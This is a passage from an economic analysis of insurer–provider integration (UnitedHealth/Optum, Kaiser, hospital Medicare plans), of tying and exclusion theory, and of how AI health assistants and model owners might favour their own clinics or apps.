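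Arnold thinks the medical loss ratio rule is the most likely explanation. An insurer with strong competitors may have to spend 90% or 95% of premiums on care to keep its customers, so a minimum of 80% or 85% makes no difference. An insurer that dominates its market could spend less, so it gains more from a way around the rule. The larger premium in UnitedHealthcare's strongest markets fits this explanation.

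UnitedHealthcare may also be overpaying Optum to help it defeat independent practices. Arnold considers this a smaller concern for now, because in most places Optum's doctors still need patients from other insurers and UnitedHealthcare's members still want access to other doctors.

UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong". It said that it pays Optum rates in line with those it pays other practices, and that the study's funders, Arnold Ventures and the Commonwealth Fund, have known biases. It also argued that an insurer paying 17% too much could not offer competitive plans. That argument is not very convincing, because an overpayment to Optum stays inside the group. The parent company could accept a smaller profit on insurance in exchange for a larger one on care.

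The company's objection to the sample is stronger. Fierce Healthcare's *Study suggests UnitedHealthcare pays Optum docs more than other providers* reported that UnitedHealthcare paid only 705 of the prices to Optum. The 61% figure is based on only some of those. The prices also come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether a practice became more expensive after joining Optum.

Even if the 17% is right, it doesn't show how much more patients paid overall. Patients who had not yet met their deductible would have paid the higher price themselves. For everyone else, the effect depends on premiums, which the study did not measure.

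### Surgery centres that Optum bought

Another team, at Cornell University, studied what happens to rival insurers when Optum buys a business. It looked at 24 ambulatory surgery centres, which perform operations that need no overnight stay, and used insurance claims from 2015 to 2018 to compare them with a control group before and after Optum took them over. The data left out UnitedHealthcare, so any change in price affected its competitors.

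*Optum's provider acquisitions tied to price increases for rival insurers* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) reports that prices at the surgery centres rose by 11%, or $239 per procedure, across seven common services. The rise began about six months after the takeover and lasted until the data ended. Most of it came from the fees of doctors Optum employed. Where Optum's practices and surgery centres were close together, the increase was more than $370.

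This is the opposite of Cournot's result, in which joining two links lowers the total price. The likely reason is that insurers and clinics bargain over prices. Before the purchase, an insurer that rejected a surgery centre's terms would lose only that centre. Afterwards it might lose Optum's doctors as well, so Optum could demand higher prices. Cournot's model leaves out this pressure because its sellers set prices without bargaining.

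The researchers put the extra cost at $10.1 million a year for the seven services, and at more than $67 million if other services followed the same pattern. SCA Health, Optum's surgery business, replied that the study relied on "narrow datasets and limited markets" and that its centres provide affordable care.

The same team looked for steering and found no significant overall change in referrals after Optum bought doctors' practices. Before the purchases, these practices already sent 81.3% of patients to surgery centres rather than hospitals, compared with 69.8% at other practices. Optum seems to have bought practices that already referred patients the way it wanted. Healthcare Dive mentions some evidence of extra referrals to Optum's own centres in areas where it had a heavy presence. Surgery centres usually cost less than hospitals, so such a shift could save money while also helping Optum.

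Prices don't rise after every acquisition. *The Impact of Health Insurer Acquisitions of Physician Practices on Prices* examined 12 practices that Optum acquired between 2015 and 2019 and found no statistically significant average change in what competing insurers paid for office visits. At the largest practice, however, the price of a visit by an existing patient rose by 4.5% relative to the control group. This result and the surgery-centre results both suggest that local size matters more than ownership alone.

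A September 2026 study complicates the argument about internal prices. Researchers from Brown, Columbia, RAND and Cornell compared the facility fees that insurers negotiated in 2023, which cover the use of a surgery centre but not the doctor's fee. *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures*, in Becker's ASC Review, gives the average fees for arthroscopy (a keyhole operation on a joint) and colonoscopy.

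| Procedure and centre | UnitedHealthcare's fee | Other insurers' fee | UnitedHealthcare's discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthroscopy, centre UnitedHealth owns | $4,401 | $5,840 | 25% |
| Arthroscopy, other centres | $5,463 | $7,149 | 24% |
| Colonoscopy, centre UnitedHealth owns | $1,690 | $3,315 | 49% |
| Colonoscopy, other centres | $2,618 | $3,502 | 25% |

UnitedHealthcare paid about a quarter less than its rivals for arthroscopy whether or not its parent owned the centre, so ownership probably explains little of that discount. For colonoscopy, the discount was almost twice as large at centres its parent owned as at other centres. An insurer trying to inflate its medical spending would instead pay its parent's centres more.

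Arnold and Fulton's results could still be correct, because they examined doctors' practices in 2024 rather than facility fees in 2023. But the two studies together make it hard to believe that UnitedHealth sets all its internal prices by one simple rule. A group might raise some prices to satisfy the loss ratio rule and lower others so that its insurance looks cheap to employers.

The September study also found no sign that competitors paid higher facility fees at UnitedHealth's centres than elsewhere. For arthroscopy they paid $1,309 less, which the study suggests might reflect lower operating costs. This is consistent with the Cornell team's 11%, which came mostly from doctors' fees. That figure was also a change over time, and a centre can raise its prices after a takeover and still charge less than other centres.

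### Hospitals with their own Medicare plans

Some hospitals have entered insurance by starting a Medicare Advantage plan or sharing one with an insurer. Mackleby and colleagues (2026), in *Most Hospitals With Vertically Integrated MA Plans Charge Similar Prices*, matched such plans with hospitals' negotiated prices for 2024. Between 66% and 73% of the hospitals charged affiliated and unaffiliated plans similar amounts. On average, though, an affiliated plan paid 5.3% more for the same procedure at the same hospital. The difference was larger for inpatient care and in places where a few insurers dominated Medicare Advantage.

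The loss ratio rule may explain some of this, but many hospital-owned plans don't seem to need a way round it. *Hospital–Medicare Advantage vertical integration and medical loss ratios* (Bejarano, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 organisations that run Medicare Advantage plans. Those belonging to hospitals spent 94.3% of premiums on claims, well above the 85% minimum, compared with 89.7% for organisations with no hospital ties. Insurers in partnership with hospitals were much closer to the minimum, at 86.7%, and so had more to gain from higher internal prices.

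Brookings' *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses* tested the promised savings more directly. If common ownership removes mark-ups or improves coordination, plans that buy more from sister companies should spend less per member. In data from 2016 to 2019, however, spending per member was 1.41% higher when the share of spending going to sister companies was 10 percentage points higher. Adjusting for members' health reduced the difference to 1.15%, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The plans may also have differed in other ways, so the result is weak evidence of waste, but it doesn't show a large saving.

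### Kaiser Permanente and other integrated systems

Supporters of integration usually point to Kaiser Permanente, which combines an insurer with hospitals and groups of doctors. Members pay a premium, and Kaiser has to provide their care out of that money, so an unnecessary scan costs Kaiser money instead of earning it a fee. *Market landscape and insurer–provider integration* notes that this kind of fixed payment can link clinical and financial incentives but may also tempt an owner to limit care.

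The best evidence that such a system can cost less is quite old. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s, researchers randomly assigned people either to ordinary fee-for-service insurance or to Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound, an integrated system. Costs were 28% lower at Group Health. *Provider-owned insurers in the individual market* calls this the most rigorous comparison available. Because assignment was random, the savings can't be explained by healthier people choosing the integrated system, as they might be in nearly all the later studies.

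Lower costs don't always mean lower premiums. *Plan-provider integration, premiums, and quality in the Medicare Advantage market* (Frakt, Pizer and Feldman, 2013) found that integrated plans charged more even after accounting for their higher quality ratings. *Medicare Advantage Plan and Health System Vertical Integration, 2011-2020* (Bejarano, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) separated three long-established systems (Kaiser, Geisinger and Intermountain) from newer ones. In 2020 the established plans averaged 4.6 out of 5 stars in the government's ratings and charged a monthly premium of about $55. Plans without integration averaged 3.5 stars and $31. Newer integrated plans charged $46, about 50% more than plans without integration, for almost the same rating (3.6 stars).

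Patients' reports follow a similar pattern. In *Vertical Integration and Care Experiences Among Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries* (2024), Bejarano, Ryan and colleagues analysed 857,695 survey responses. On a 0-to-100 scale, members of the three established systems rated their drug plan 3.7 points higher and getting care quickly 2.6 points higher than members of non-integrated plans did. Across all integrated plans, most differences were tiny, and members rated getting the prescription drugs they needed 1.8 points lower. Healthier people tended to join the established plans, which may explain some of their higher ratings.

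In *Hospital–Medicare Advantage Vertical Integration and Cardiopulmonary Care in Integrated Hospitals*, Bejarano, Dixit and colleagues (2025) compared about 1.06 million admissions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Patients treated at the hospital that owned their Medicare Advantage plan were 0.61 percentage points less likely to die there than similar patients with no hospital-owned plan, a relative reduction of 11%. They were also less likely to need intensive care or to return within 30 days.

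The researchers also compared these results with those of patients whose plan belonged to a different hospital. Those patients had chosen a hospital-owned plan too, so this comparison largely removes differences in who joins one. Deaths and readmissions no longer differed significantly, but stays were still shorter and intensive care less common under integration. Integration may therefore make care more economical without saving as many lives as the first comparison suggests.

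Results from the individual insurance market are also encouraging. Hua and Cho found that insurers linked to hospitals or large groups of doctors had quality ratings 0.65 stars higher than other insurers, with no significant difference in premiums. The linked insurers' loss ratios were also 5.8 percentage points higher. A regulator could not tell from that ratio alone whether members were getting more care or the group was paying itself more, so Hua and Cho suggest also checking quality ratings.

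Integration looks much less attractive when hospitals buy doctors' practices and earn a fee for each service. *Effects of vertical integration on providers' billing and practice patterns in ESI* (Chang, Picher and colleagues, 2026) followed practices from the year before such a purchase to the year after. Visits billed at the highest level of complexity rose from 4.3% to 7.1% of the total. The share of laboratory tests done at hospital facilities rose from 32% to 65%, even though hospital laboratories charge about three times as much as independent ones for common tests. The study had no control group, but the researchers saw no similar rise in billing among patients with employer insurance generally.

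These hospital systems owned successive links, much as Kaiser does, but they earned money from extra tests. How a firm earns its income seems to matter at least as much as how many links it owns.

### What carries over to AI bundles

None of these studies covers an AI assistant. The time savings carry over to one most easily, because they come from sparing people the work between links. AI should increase these savings, since an assistant can fill in forms and track down a missing prescription at very little cost. But an independent assistant can offer much the same savings, so they are a better argument for letting systems exchange information than for letting one firm own both the clinic and the pharmacy.

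Removing stacked mark-ups is likely to matter less for now. The links that assistant companies have bought or built, such as primary care clinics and online pharmacies, face plenty of competition in most cities. Larger mark-ups are more likely in hospital care and patented medicines, which these companies don't control. A low price for a message visit isn't by itself evidence that common ownership has saved anything, because it may reflect cheap technology, an introductory offer or an attempt to win pharmacy customers.

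The loss ratio rule would matter to an AI bundle if an insurer bought an assistant and paid it a fee for every conversation. If those fees counted as medical spending, the insurer could raise them just as it can raise payments to its clinics. Regulators would find it even harder to judge a fair price for AI advice than for an office visit, because traditional Medicare publishes a price for the visit and AI advice has no equally settled benchmark.

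The surgery-centre study is relevant to any company that also sells its bundled services to outsiders. Such a company might offer its own users cheap appointments while charging other assistants or insurers more for the same clinics. Its users would see only the lower price. Whether the company could shut rivals out altogether is a separate question, but charging them more can do damage even if it never refuses to deal with them.

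The quality gains at Kaiser and similar systems are the hardest to transfer. These organisations spent decades building shared records, and they mostly pay their doctors salaries. A technology company could buy clinics in a year without acquiring these ways of working. Amazon earns a fee for each message visit and can make another sale if its pharmacy fills the prescription, which puts it closer to the hospitals that bought practices than to Kaiser. One Medical's flat annual fee gives the company some reason to avoid needless virtual visits, but no reason to sell less medicine through its pharmacy.

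## When selling the links together shuts out rivals

A company that controls one link of a healthcare visit can try to win another by tying, which means selling one product only to buyers who also take a second. An assistant company might, for example, book patients only into its own clinics. Economists have found that a monopolist can gain from tying, contrary to what many of them once thought, and can drive out better or cheaper rivals. Both happen only under certain conditions, most of which AI health assistants don't yet seem to meet.

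### Why a monopolist might gain nothing

Suppose one company makes the only assistant, and nobody can get a clinic visit without it. Each patient would pay up to $100 for the assistant and a visit together. Competing clinics charge $40 for a visit, which is what it costs them, so the company can charge $60 for the assistant. If it instead sells the assistant only with a visit to its own clinic, it can charge $100 for the pair, but the visit costs it $40 to provide, so it still earns $60.

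The company even benefits from good rival clinics. If they cut the cost of a visit to $35, it can charge $65 for the assistant. If they improve the visit so that patients value the pair at $110, it can charge $70. It would lose these gains if it tied the assistant to its own clinics.

Economists call this the single monopoly profit argument. It came out of the University of Chicago, where Aaron Director taught it, and the legal scholar Richard Posner gave a well-known version in 1976. A customer will pay $1 for a calculation that needs one second of computer time and ten punch cards. A computer monopolist can charge 90 cents for the second and let the customer buy cards elsewhere at a cent each. Or it can insist on selling the cards itself at 10 cents each, but then it has to give away the computer time.

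The argument mattered because American courts had treated tying as almost automatically illegal since 1922. *An Introduction to Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston* (Garcés, 2012) describes the harmless motives that economists proposed instead. Two products may cost less to make or sell together, a manufacturer may want to stop poor parts from spoiling its machine, or a printer company may use ink sales to charge heavy users more. Courts gradually became more cautious about condemning tying, and in 1984 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Louisiana hospital that used only one firm's anaesthetists.

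The Chicago argument depends on several assumptions, which in the clinic example are:

- Every visit requires the company's assistant, and no other assistant will do.
- Clinics have no fixed costs, so losing patients never forces one to close.
- No clinic will ever make an assistant of its own.
- A product is worth the same to each user however many others use it.
- The company sells directly to patients and can charge them the assistant's full value.

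### Rivals with fixed costs

Suppose a clinic network has fixed costs of $4,000 a week and 1,000 weekly visits, each of which brings in $5 more than it costs to provide. The visits contribute $5,000, so the network makes a $1,000 profit. An assistant company then opens its own clinics and sends its users only to them, which takes 400 weekly visits from the network. The remaining 600 contribute $3,000, which doesn't cover the fixed costs, so the network closes.

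Whinston's *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1989) gave the first formal account of how tying could profitably shut out rivals. Chicago School economists had assumed that rivals in the second market would keep selling at the same price whatever the monopolist did. That assumption rules out the main worry about tying, that rivals will leave the market.

But even with fixed costs, Whinston found that driving out rivals is unprofitable if every buyer of the second product also needs the monopolist's first one. The assistant company would earn more by keeping the network open and charging more for the assistant. The 600 remaining patients change this, because they book by phone and never pay for the assistant. Once the network has closed, the company's own clinics can charge them more, and an extra $10 a visit would bring in up to $6,000 a week.

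Exclusion can also be profitable if patients could use a second-best assistant instead, such as a free general chatbot. The chatbot limits what the company can charge for its own assistant, so the company can't collect all the extra value that a good rival clinic creates. It may therefore prefer to shut the clinic out and take its business.

A tie can also make the company compete much harder on price. Suppose 1,000 patients each value the assistant at $10, whether or not they see a doctor, and the assistant costs nothing to run. A visit costs the company's clinics $45 to provide and the rival network $40. If the company sells the assistant and visits separately, it earns $10 per patient on the assistant. The network wins all the visits at just under $45, earning nearly $5 on each.

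If the company sells only the pair, a patient who chooses the network has to give up the assistant. The company can therefore charge almost $10 more than the network without losing patients. The network can't go below $40 without losing money on each visit, so the company takes every patient by charging just under $50. Although the network is the cheaper provider, it earns nothing towards its fixed costs and closes.

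While the network is still open, the tie cuts the company's earnings from $10 per patient to less than $5, so tying makes sense only if the network leaves and nobody replaces it. The company also has to be unable, or at least unlikely, to go back to separate sales. Otherwise it would sell the assistant to the network's patients and have no reason to cut its price. Product design can make the tie hard to reverse. IBM, for example, faced accusations that it built extra memory into its computers to keep out rival memory makers. Similarly, an assistant that can read only the calendars of the company's own clinics would be harder to undo than a discount.

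Whinston's results don't justify banning ties. If enough people dislike the assistant, a tie drives them to the rival and raises the rival's profits. Society may also save money when one of two half-empty clinic networks closes. But in the models where the rival leaves the market, consumers often pay more for everything.

### Protecting the first monopoly

A company may tie two products to protect a monopoly it already has. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman described this possibility in 2002 using a two-period model. In the first period, a monopolist controls the main product and a rival makes only a product that goes with it. In the second, the rival may be able to make the main product too. If the monopolist ties the two products in the first period, the rival can lose the sales that would have made it worthwhile to start making the main product.

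A large clinic network has patients, records and a trusted name, so it might well develop its own assistant. Suppose the present assistant company earns $60,000 a week, and competition from the network would halve that. A tie that costs the company $10,000 a week for a year is a good investment if it keeps the network out for at least the following year, even if the company's clinics never make a profit.

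Waldman writes in *Theories of Tying and Implications for Antitrust* that this model roughly formalises the US Justice Department's argument about Microsoft and Netscape. In the 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. Netscape made the leading web browser, which worked on Windows and on competing operating systems. If programmers wrote their software to run in the browser, people could leave Windows without losing their programs. Netscape could therefore weaken the Windows monopoly without making an operating system.

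Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, and built it into Windows. It stopped computer makers from removing the browser and made deals with internet providers that kept most of their customers away from Netscape, a rival browser. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court held that much of this conduct had illegally maintained the Windows monopoly.

The court was more cautious about the tie itself, ruling that judges should weigh the harms and benefits of tying in platform software before finding it illegal, partly because such products were so new. The government then dropped the tying claim. The case is therefore a weak precedent against bundling in general, though it is a strong one against protecting a monopoly by shutting out a potential challenger.

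The appeals court also threw out an order to split Microsoft in two. Under a settlement that a judge approved in 2002, Microsoft had to let computer makers install and display rival browsers, and could not punish them for it. It also had to share technical information that other companies' software needed to work with Windows. It did not have to remove Internet Explorer's code from Windows. These duties ended in 2011.

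The settlement came too late for Netscape, which AOL, an internet provider, bought in 1999 and dismantled in 2003. Windows stayed dominant on personal computers, but Internet Explorer eventually lost its lead after Firefox arrived in 2004 and Google's Chrome in 2008. The settlement may have helped these browsers by limiting Microsoft's power to block them, but its effect is hard to separate from their appeal.

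Zocdoc is perhaps the company in the healthcare chain most like Netscape, because it works with several competing assistants and could develop its own. An assistant company that feared this could build a private booking system and stop sending patients to Zocdoc. For now, Amazon, Google and Meta are sending patients to Zocdoc instead.

### Rivals that sell only one link

Bundling can keep out a new competitor even if the company selling the bundle isn't trying to. According to Garcés's summary, the economist Barry Nalebuff's 2004 paper *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* found that a bundle can leave a rival with too few customers to enter either market profitably, partly because it helps the established firm price more efficiently.

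For example, suppose a company has the only assistant and the only clinic in a town with 100 potential customers. The values they place on the assistant and on a clinic visit are independent, and each is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Neither product costs anything to supply. If the company sells them separately, its best price for each is $50, and it earns $5,000 in total. If it sells them only as a pair, for $80, 68 people buy and it earns $5,440. So the company has a good reason to bundle even if it has no competitors.

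Suppose a new clinic is considering opening and expects the company to keep its prices. If the company sells visits and the assistant separately, the clinic can charge just under $50 and win 50 patients, which brings in almost $2,500. If the company sells them as a bundle, the clinic's best price is about $29, which attracts only the 36 or so people who want a visit but care little about the assistant, and brings in about $1,050. If the clinic's fixed costs were $1,500, it would open in the first case but not in the second.

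A competitor could avoid this problem by offering both products or by partnering with an independent assistant. Nalebuff's argument therefore applies best where the assistant market is also hard to enter, and it is much weaker if a new clinic can reach patients through Gemini or Muse.

### Products that insurers can't do without

An insurer or employer may choose a patient's assistant, much as insurers already choose which hospitals to cover. *Monopolization with Must-Haves* (Ide and Montero, 2024) studies markets in which distributors compete for customers who like to get everything in one place. A product becomes a must-have if a distributor has to keep carrying it as long as its competitors offer it.

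Suppose an insurer earns $50 a year on each of its 1,000 members. If it dropped a popular assistant, 200 of them would move to insurers that kept it, and the insurer would lose $10,000 a year. The assistant company offers its product only to insurers that use its clinics exclusively, which costs this insurer $8,000 a year more than independent clinics would. The insurer accepts because losing the assistant would cost it more. If its competitors face the same choice, they accept too, and premiums rise.

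This strategy depends on people getting more value from the assistant than they pay for it, because that extra value is why they would change insurer to keep it. It doesn't need economies of scale. Ide and Montero point to a lawsuit against Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group. The plaintiffs alleged that insurers needed some of Sutter's hospitals to offer a marketable plan, and that Sutter used those hospitals to make insurers accept its others at inflated prices.

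Banning the tie might not help, because if distributors compete closely, the supplier can get much the same result by giving the must-have product to only one of them. In Ide and Montero's model, a ban on tying or exclusivity reliably helps consumers only when combined with a ban on refusing to supply some distributors or treating them worse. They acknowledge that competition authorities may lack the information to enforce this remedy.

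### Free products and products that people share

Many assistants are free, at least in their basic versions, so their makers don't collect the full value from users. In the first example, a patient with a free assistant pays $40 for a visit and keeps $60 of value. A company that tied the assistant to the visit and charged $55 for the visit would earn $15 instead of nothing. This works only if patients can't get a similar assistant elsewhere, or they would switch and pay $40.

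Giving away the second product can also make it hard for rivals to compete. A rival can undercut a $29 visit, but it can't sensibly undercut a free one. Unless its visits are clearly better, it has to find customers the free offer doesn't reach.

Ties are especially effective when people benefit from using the same product as others, which economists call a network effect. *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025) shows that a tie can then be profitable even if the company could easily reverse it and the rival stays in business. The paper applies this theory to Microsoft's bundling of Office with Teams, its messaging and meeting app.

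Suppose one buyer values Office at $15 and another at $10. Microsoft charges both $10, so the first buyer gets $5 more in value than they pay. A rival's messaging service is worth $1 more to each buyer than Teams, and either service is worth an extra $2 if both buyers use it. If Microsoft sells Office and Teams separately, the rival wins the messaging sales because its service is better.

Microsoft now sells Office only with Teams, for $10.50. The first buyer accepts the bundle even if the rival's messaging service is free, because refusing would mean going without Office. The second buyer then has a reason to want Teams too, because the first uses it. Microsoft earns $21 instead of $20, and both buyers end up using the worse messaging service.

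The European Commission opened an investigation into Teams in July 2023, after a complaint from Slack, a competitor. Microsoft began selling Office without Teams in Europe that October and worldwide in April 2024. In the model, the advantage disappears if everyone can use both messaging services at no cost.

Network effects are probably weak in most clinic visits, since a patient's sore throat treatment doesn't improve when a neighbour uses the same clinic. They could be stronger for payments, shared family records, or an assistant that improves by learning from more users. Choi and colleagues also warn that ties are more likely to do harm when the main product is free and funded by advertising. Bundling can sometimes do good by attracting people who had found the main product too expensive, but this benefit doesn't arise when the product is already free.

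### Worse access at the same price

A company can weaken its rivals without refusing to deal with them or charging them more. Its assistant could list an outside clinic but update the clinic's calendar only once an hour, so patients keep choosing slots that are already taken. It could also skip the insurance check or fail to send the patient's records ahead.

Suppose that, because of this treatment, the clinic network from the earlier example loses 50 of its 1,000 weekly visits and spends $1 on extra work for each of the rest. The network now earns $4 on each of 950 visits, or $3,800, which is less than its fixed costs of $4,000. It closes even though the assistant company never turned down a booking.

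Firms that build products on another company's AI model face a similar risk. They depend on inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) describes how a model's owner could favour its own products by giving outside firms slower answers, more errors, tighter limits on how much text they can submit, or fewer features. The paper notes that the owner may prefer to keep rivals "living but not thriving", because a wide choice of outside products makes its platform more attractive.

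This conduct is hard to prove, because a company can often cite limited capacity, safety or abuse prevention as the reason. Its own products may also be faster for good technical reasons, such as running in the same data centre as the model. Besanson and Celani suggest sending similar requests through both routes, under the same contract terms and in the same region. Auditors would investigate if the slowest response times, or the share of requests refused, differed by more than about 15% for a week without a documented reason.

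### A formal model of AI inference

A companion paper with the same main title, *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), turns this argument into a mathematical model. In it, one company owns an AI model, runs its own app and sells access to the model to several rival apps. The company first sets the price of access and the quality of service that each app receives. Rivals then decide whether to enter the market, how much to invest and what to charge, and consumers choose among the apps.

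The company gives rivals worse service than its own app if

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How much of an app's quality depends on the AI service |
| m | The company's profit margin on its own app |
| S | The market share of the company's app |
| s | The market share of each rival app |
| p | The price a rival pays for access |
| ρ | The probability that a rival enters |
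| η | How strongly entry responds to the quality of service |
| q | The quality of service that rivals receive |

The left side measures what the company gains from customers who switch to its app because it gives that app better service and rival apps worse service. The right side measures the access fees it loses because fewer rivals enter. The company therefore has more reason to give rivals worse service when its own app is very profitable, and less reason when access fees are high or rivals can easily go elsewhere.

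In a two-period extension, the company treats rivals well until they have built their products around its model, then lets the service get worse. Another extension covers models that a company withholds from most customers. In April 2026, for instance, only about a dozen partners could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Besanson accepts that a company may have good safety reasons for such limits, and notes that the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic.

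Besanson then applied the model to real companies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reported gap between the service a company gives its own app and the service it gives rivals was 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Besanson calculated these figures from the model and a set of assumed values rather than measuring them.

The figure for Google doesn't follow from the formula. The gap should equal the left side minus the right side, divided by a cost term that Besanson sets at 1. The paper uses α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and 20 rivals for Google, so the left side can't exceed 0.084 whatever Google's market share. With p = 0.15, ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the right side is at least 0.0375. The gap is therefore at most about 0.05. If we also solve the model's equations for q, the gap turns negative, so rivals would get better service than Google's own app.

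The ranking of companies is doubtful for the same reason. Besanson says it depends mainly on profit margins and on how many other products a company owns, but the number of products doesn't appear in the formula. Besanson also estimates that unequal treatment costs society $35 billion to $95 billion a year, a range that mostly reflects an assumed loss of $8 to $25 per user.

Besanson acknowledges other limits. The model has only one supplier of AI, although at least three large ones compete for business customers. It treats all rivals as identical and leaves out software that lets an app switch between AI models. Such software would make poor service less profitable. The paper is useful for explaining what would make a company more or less likely to discriminate, but it provides no evidence that any company does so.

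Some of the paper's market data are more informative than its calibration. By one estimate, Anthropic had 32% of business use of AI models through direct software connections, OpenAI had 25% and Google had 20%. A company building a health app can therefore choose among several suppliers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers and outside developers, while two-thirds of OpenAI's came from ChatGPT. On those figures, OpenAI had less to lose by giving outside apps worse service, but doing so would still have put a third of its revenue at risk.

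### When exclusion would pay for an AI bundle

Different ways of shutting out rivals work under different conditions. For example, Whinston's price war works only if a rival closes, but a tie that relies on network effects can work even if the rival stays in business. The table applies the main conditions to American healthcare assistants in late 2026.

| Condition | Why it matters | Does it appear to hold? |
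|---|---|---|
| Users can't easily replace the assistant | Otherwise they leave instead of accepting the tie | Not for symptom advice, which several companies offer free |
| Rivals in the other link have high fixed costs | Losing some customers can then force them to close | Probably for national delivery pharmacies and virtual clinics, less so for a local practice |
| The bundle takes a large share of rivals' customers | Small losses rarely force anyone out | Probably not yet, since booking through AI agents only began to grow quickly this summer |
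| The company gains once rivals are weaker | Exclusion usually costs money at first | Unclear for clinics, more plausible where a rival might launch its own assistant |
| The company can keep users from mixing suppliers | Users who can mix will pick the best of each | Mostly not, since Amazon's assistant can book outside clinics and patients can use any pharmacy |

Amazon's free message visits come closest to meeting these conditions. Most Prime members would probably keep their subscription even without the health offer. That gives Amazon a large group of potential patients, and a separate virtual clinic charging $29 a visit would struggle to win them. Virtual clinics also have to pay for software, licences and clinicians on call before they see their first patient.

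Still, five free visits could be a way to introduce people to a new service. Exclusion would be a more convincing explanation if Amazon lost money on the visits for a long time, then raised prices or removed outside clinics after competitors had closed. So far patients have gained from the offer, and Amazon's published results contain no evidence that a rival has closed because of it.

Economists disagree about how long authorities should wait for such evidence. Waldman argues that courts should rarely intervene, because most ties save money and judges are bad at identifying the ones that don't. This is a good reason to leave ordinary discounts alone, but it is less persuasive when the company might be shutting out a future competitor to its main product, because a court can't easily bring that competitor back, as Netscape's fate showed.

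Worse access for rivals is probably the more immediate risk, because it can happen without a formal tie or a rival's exit. A company only has to control a connection that others use and sell something that competes with them. Amazon already does both when its assistant books outside clinics, and so do AI companies that sell access to their models while running their own health assistants. As of April 2026, according to Besanson, no public data systematically compared the service AI companies give their own products with the service they give others.

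## How an assistant steers people to a supplier

An assistant can send patients to its operator's own clinics without a formal tie or a refusal to deal. It only has to favor them when choosing which clinics to look up, mention and list first. Experiments in simulated shops have found that AI agents respond to a product's position and wording as well as its price and quality, in ways that differ between models. These experiments are only indirect evidence of how assistants choose clinics, which few researchers have tested.

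### Five steps from request to booking

Suppose the person with the sore throat asks an assistant to find a clinic for this afternoon. The assistant retrieves some candidates, ranks them, picks the ones that seem best, shows the person a short answer, and books an appointment once the person agrees. The operator's interests can affect every step.

| Step | What happens | How the operator's own clinic could gain | How a commission or advertisement could enter |
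|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The assistant searches the web, a directory or a booking network | It checks its own clinics' calendars first and stops if it finds a slot | It searches only a network whose members pay |
| Ordering | Software lists the candidates for the model to read | The software puts its own clinic at the top | Clinics pay for higher places |
| Picking | The model weighs price, distance, ratings and descriptions | A label such as "recommended" goes to its own clinic | The model's instructions favour partners |
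| Display | The person sees a few clinics | Its own clinic gets a fuller description and a booking button | An advertisement appears beside the answer |
| Confirmation | The person approves the booking | Its own clinic is the default, the option that applies if the person makes no choice | A discount applies only at a partner clinic |

A modest commission can change which clinic an assistant recommends when two are nearly equal. Suppose the operator scores each clinic by its value to the patient plus w times the commission it pays. Clinic A is worth $5 more to the patient, but only clinic B pays a commission, of $20. The assistant then ranks B first whenever w is greater than 0.25. Over 10,000 bookings of B, the operator collects $200,000 and patients lose $50,000, but each patient loses only $5, too little to notice.

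Confirmation is a fairly weak safeguard because it comes after the assistant has narrowed the options. As with Zocdoc's consent rule, the person may never learn which clinics the assistant left out, and rejecting a 3 p.m. appointment means starting again.

### Why an absent clinic can't easily complain

If 1,000 patients ask an assistant for a clinic in a town, it might retrieve one local clinic for 500 of them, show it to 200, and book it for 60. Bookings would fall to 30 if the operator changed the search to retrieve the clinic half as often, or if the assistant retrieved it as often as before but showed it half as often. The clinic would see only the drop in bookings, which a quiet month could also explain.

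A clinic ranked twentieth in a public directory is better off than one left out of an assistant's answer. The ranked clinic can record its position, compare itself with the clinics above it and complain, and a determined patient can scroll down to find it. The omitted clinic has to show that it belonged in a private answer written for one patient's symptoms, insurance and location. That patient is unlikely to complain, having never heard of the clinic.

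France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, described the same problem in online shopping in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). According to this opinion, agents typically present a few offers, at least three, and the operator's instructions fix their number and layout. A search engine or shop usually lists at least ten on its first page. Users can get more from an agent, but they have to think to ask. Visibility also tends to be all or nothing, because an agent leaves out any web page it doesn't find usable. One online retailer told the authority that it wanted operators to explain their agents' rankings and perhaps let sellers challenge them.

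### Where ChatGPT and Gemini look

The authority also tested the retrieval step. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, it asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 shopping questions about electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels. It then asked 200 follow-up questions about prices at French retailers. Both assistants had web search switched on, and the authority recorded which websites they consulted.

The two assistants relied on different sites. For the 350 opening questions, ChatGPT's most common source was the discussion site Reddit, which it consulted 306 times but cited only twice. Gemini's was YouTube, which it consulted 68 times. Gemini used the price-comparison site Idealo for 174 of the 200 follow-up questions, which asked for actual offers. ChatGPT often translated the French questions into English before searching, which brought in more English-language sources.

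The range of sources also varied by subject. For 100 questions about transport, ChatGPT drew on 42 different websites and Gemini on 112. For only 50 questions about hotels, ChatGPT drew on 152 and Gemini on 276. A supplier might therefore be easy to find through one assistant and almost impossible to find through the other, even if neither operator means to exclude it.

The authority warned that its results were not statistically significant. Some of its percentages also need careful reading. For example, it reports that ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 49% of the follow-up questions, but 171 consultations out of 200 questions would be 86%. The authority seems to have divided by 350 instead of 200.

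A more basic limit for studying steering is that the authority reported on the assistants' sources but not on the products they recommended. It also accessed the assistants through developer APIs. Gemini's consumer version seems to include more of Google's own services, so self-preferencing might be easier to find there.

### Position in a simulated shop

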